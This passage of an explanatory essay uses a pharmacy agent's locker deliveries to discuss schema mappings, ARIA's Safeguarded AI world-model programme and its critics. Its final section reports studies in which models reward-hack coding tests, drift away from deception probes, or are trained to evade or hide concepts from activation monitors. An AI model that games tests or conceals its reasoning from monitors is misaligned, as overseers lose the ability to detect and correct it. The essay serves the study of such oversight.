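For the pharmacy, a larger problem is that a translation can be false without any attack. An agent that marks a locker parcel as delivered is following its user's instructions, so an attack benchmark wouldn't count the false translation as a failure. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that their four relations can't yet express richer conditions or timing. "Before her tablets run out" is a matter of timing, and "no ibuprofen if he has kidney disease" is a condition.

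### Carrying data and queries to new tables

Database researchers have a well-developed theory of how to keep information usable when its structure changes. A schema describes a database's tables, their columns and the links between them. A schema mapping relates one schema to another.

Suppose the pharmacy's old database has one table of orders, each with a patient and a status. The new one has a table of orders and a separate table of events, each with a time and a place. Part of the mapping could be:

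Old(*i*, *p*, "delivered") → ∃*t*, *l* : Order(*i*, *p*) ∧ Event(*i*, "handover", *t*, *l*)

For every order *i* for patient *p* listed as "delivered" in the old table, the new database has an order and a handover event at some time *t* and place *l*. The old table doesn't contain the time or place, so the migration fills in placeholders.

Ronald Fagin, Phokion Kolaitis, Renée Miller and Lucian Popa developed this approach, called data exchange, in the early 2000s. Its standard for answering queries is that a program should return only certain answers, meaning those that are correct whatever the placeholders stand for. The program can find the delivered orders by looking for handover events, but if someone asks which orders the courier handed over at the patient's door, it should return none of the migrated ones. An agent using this standard would not treat an old "delivered" status as evidence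 about where the parcel went.

Another approach, which the mathematician David Spivak developed, uses category theory, the study of objects and the arrows between them. Each table is an object, and each link from one table to another is an arrow. A mapping *F* from the old schema to the new one takes tables to tables and links to links or chains of links. If *I* is the data in the new database, the old view of it is

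Δ_F(*I*) = *I* ∘ *F*

To run an old query, the program uses *F* to find where each old table now is, then reads the data there. If a second mapping *G* leads from that schema to a third, and *I* is now the data in the third, the oldest queries can use *I* ∘ *G* ∘ *F*. Developers can therefore write one mapping per change instead of one for every pair of versions.

These methods preserve structure, which isn't always enough to preserve meaning. Suppose each order has two links to the staff table, one to the person who approved it and one to the person who packed it. A mapping that swaps them keeps every order and link intact but lists the packer as the approver. De Blanc's method, which couldn't distinguish between two sealed parcels, has the same weakness. An extra constraint, such as allowing only pharmacists to approve orders, would expose some swaps, but not if the packer was also a pharmacist.

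No constraint on the tables would help with the lockers, because only the relation between the record and the world has changed. The old and new schemas are identical, so the correct mapping between them leaves everything in place.

### A world model under version control

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (writing online as davidad), makes the more ambitious proposal of including that relation in a formal model as well. AI services would help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, detailed enough to predict a plan's outcomes. People would state what they want in terms of this model, and an AI could act only on plans it had shown to meet those conditions.

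The system would keep both the model and the preferences under version control, which programmers use to record each edit and combine several people's work. It would track who had reviewed each part of the model, where reviewers deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree. When the model changed, people's preferences would have to be "rebased", or reapplied to the new version.

In the pharmacy, splitting "received" into "in the patient's hands" and "in a locker" would let the system list every preference that mentions "received". Someone could then handle the ontological crisis as a series of decisions about those preferences, but the list wouldn't show which of the new states the patient cares about.

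In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a proof that it met its specification. His specifications can refer to events in the world, so they are requirements in Jackson and Zave's sense, and the world model contains the domain assumptions. A typical one would limit the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. For the refill, this might be:

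*P*(she runs out with the agent's help but would not have without it) ≤ *p*

This condition covers only harm that the agent causes. An agent that did nothing would satisfy it, so the programme also needs specifications of success.

The models can use ranges of probabilities where nobody knows the exact value. Suppose people require that at most 10% of patients run out of tablets. In the model, pharmacists miss the deadline for up to 3% of orders, the courier misses it for up to 5%, and nothing else goes wrong. Then at most 8% of patients can run out, even if the two kinds of failure never coincide. If reviewers raise the courier's figure to 10% after phone audits, the total becomes 13%, and the proof that the requirement is met no longer holds. The pharmacy would then have to change the agent, the courier or the requirement.

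Ordinary version control suits such models poorly. Git, the most widely used system, compares files as text. Lynch (2023), in *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models*, points out that one can often rearrange parts of a scientific model without changing its meaning. Git would still report a difference. In Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024), the developer of a diagram editor says that people would need to know how the editor works internally to resolve conflicts between two versions of a file.

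Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's plan, describes a database that would compare models by their structure and check proofs whenever anyone saved a change. If two edits conflicted, it would identify the constraint they violated. It would also recheck only what a change affected. In the example above, the database would trace the edit to the courier's figure directly to the 10% limit.

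Someone still has to notice the lockers and make the edit. The plan includes monitoring for observations that don't fit the model. This could help if a hundred handovers suddenly took place at the same address, but it might not if the courier's system kept reporting each patient's home address.

### What the programme had built by 2026

In 2024, Safeguarded AI had three parts: building the modelling tools, training AI systems to use them, and applying both to physical systems such as power grids and supply chains. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team for the training work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to building the tools.

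ARIA then dropped the next funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had also disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. She considers an international agreement on gatekeepers less likely to come in time and plans to make society more resilient instead. The programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027.

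Its results so far are mainly theory, tools and early models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active and completed theory projects, which are meant to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Vilkinsons (2026), who heads the company behind the team, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that it is working with firms to test and deploy these methods.

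CatColab, a browser-based modelling tool that Ammann's plan lists as related work, already lets users reuse one model inside another. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced this feature with an example in which a single predator–prey model appears twice in a larger one, first for foxes and rabbits and then for rabbits and grass. The feature initially worked only for the simpler modelling languages, but by June it worked for all of CatColab's modelling languages, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026). A pharmacy and a hospital could similarly build their models around a shared model of a courier. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) also added definitions of database schemas. The tool's mathematics comes partly from the categorical approach to databases.

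None of this is yet a reviewed world model that can check an agent's everyday tool calls against the outcomes people want. Ammann's plan still lists the common modelling language and the versioned database as future deliverables. The move to cybersecurity may produce convincing demonstrations sooner, because Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall, and much of what people want from a firewall concerns the messages that cross the machine's boundary. For the same reason, success there would be only modest evidence that the approach can handle medicines and patients.

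### Can a proof cover people?

Dalrymple and Skalse (2024) coined "guaranteed safe AI" for the wider family of approaches that combine a world model, a formal safety specification and a way to verify that the AI meets it. Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how to produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes everything a person might do.

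This is a serious problem for the refill. A model that allows the patient to do anything is sound, but nobody can prove from it that she will take her tablets. One could perhaps prove that the right tablets reached a locker and that she received the code. Dalrymple replies to a similar worry that the specification should conservatively rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, much as laws do, and that it needn't capture everything people value. That seems reasonable for preventing disasters, but it leaves out part of what the patient asked for.

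A commenter on Dalrymple's original proposal raised a different problem, which is that an AI capable enough to find a plan that satisfies the specification will also tend to find any gap between the model and reality. The proposed safeguard is to use a large set of models and require the proof to hold for all of them, so that a plan fails if even one model represents the harm. But the set has to be wide enough to include something close to reality and narrow enough that some useful plan still passes. The commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in finding such a set.

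People may also be bad at reviewing formal models, since they struggle to evaluate formal statements of even a few hundred lines. Dalrymple points to Google's codebase, which has billions of lines, each reviewed by at least three people. He also hopes that natural abstractions will keep the models short. Code review is an encouraging precedent for catching mistakes in a program, but a reviewer who has never heard of the lockers could approve every line about couriers without noticing that the lockers are missing.

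Some critics called the whole approach vaporware. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but replied that the main position paper was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would serve as tests. That reply was fair at the time. It is weaker now that ARIA has dropped the funding round that would have tested the approach most directly on physical systems.

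### Reading a model after retraining

Retraining the agent's own model may also break any monitor that reads its activations. A simple probe is a direction *w* in activation space, and it scores an activation vector *z* by the dot product *w* · *z*. Suppose retraining rotates the direction that represents "the patient has her medicine" by an angle θ. The model still has the concept, but the old probe picks up only cos θ of the signal, which is half at 60° and nothing at 90°.

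This kind of drift happens in practice. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) describes a coding environment in which models learn to cheat by writing the expected test answers into their programs. During reinforcement learning, the models' internal representations shifted so that a deception probe no longer detected some of the cheating. The shift occurred whether or not training penalised the models for setting off the probe, so a monitor can become less reliable even without training pressure to evade it.

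Models can also learn to evade a probe when training rewards evasion. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner trained language models to avoid detection while keeping their output coherent. The models easily evaded probes that scored each token separately, and a model that had learned to evade one such probe could often evade others of the same type. Probes that combined information from the whole text were much harder to evade.

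Fitting a new probe after each round of training would deal with simple drift, but it may not be enough if the model has learned to hide concepts from probes. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) describes models that learned to conceal harmless concepts, such as which language a text was in, whenever the prompt warned that someone was probing for them. The models could then also conceal deception, which they had not been trained to hide, even from probes that the researchers fitted afterwards. The researchers trained this ability deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary retraining would produce it.

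The pharmacy could keep a few hundred orders checked by phone and test its probe on them after every update. If the old probe fails but a newly fitted one works, the representation has probably drifted. If both fail, the model might no longer represent the concept in a form the probe can read, or it might be hiding the concept. The phone-checked orders would also go out of date. A set collected before the lockers opened contains no parcels in lockers, so a probe could get every order in it right and still count a parcel in a locker as medicine in the patient's hands.
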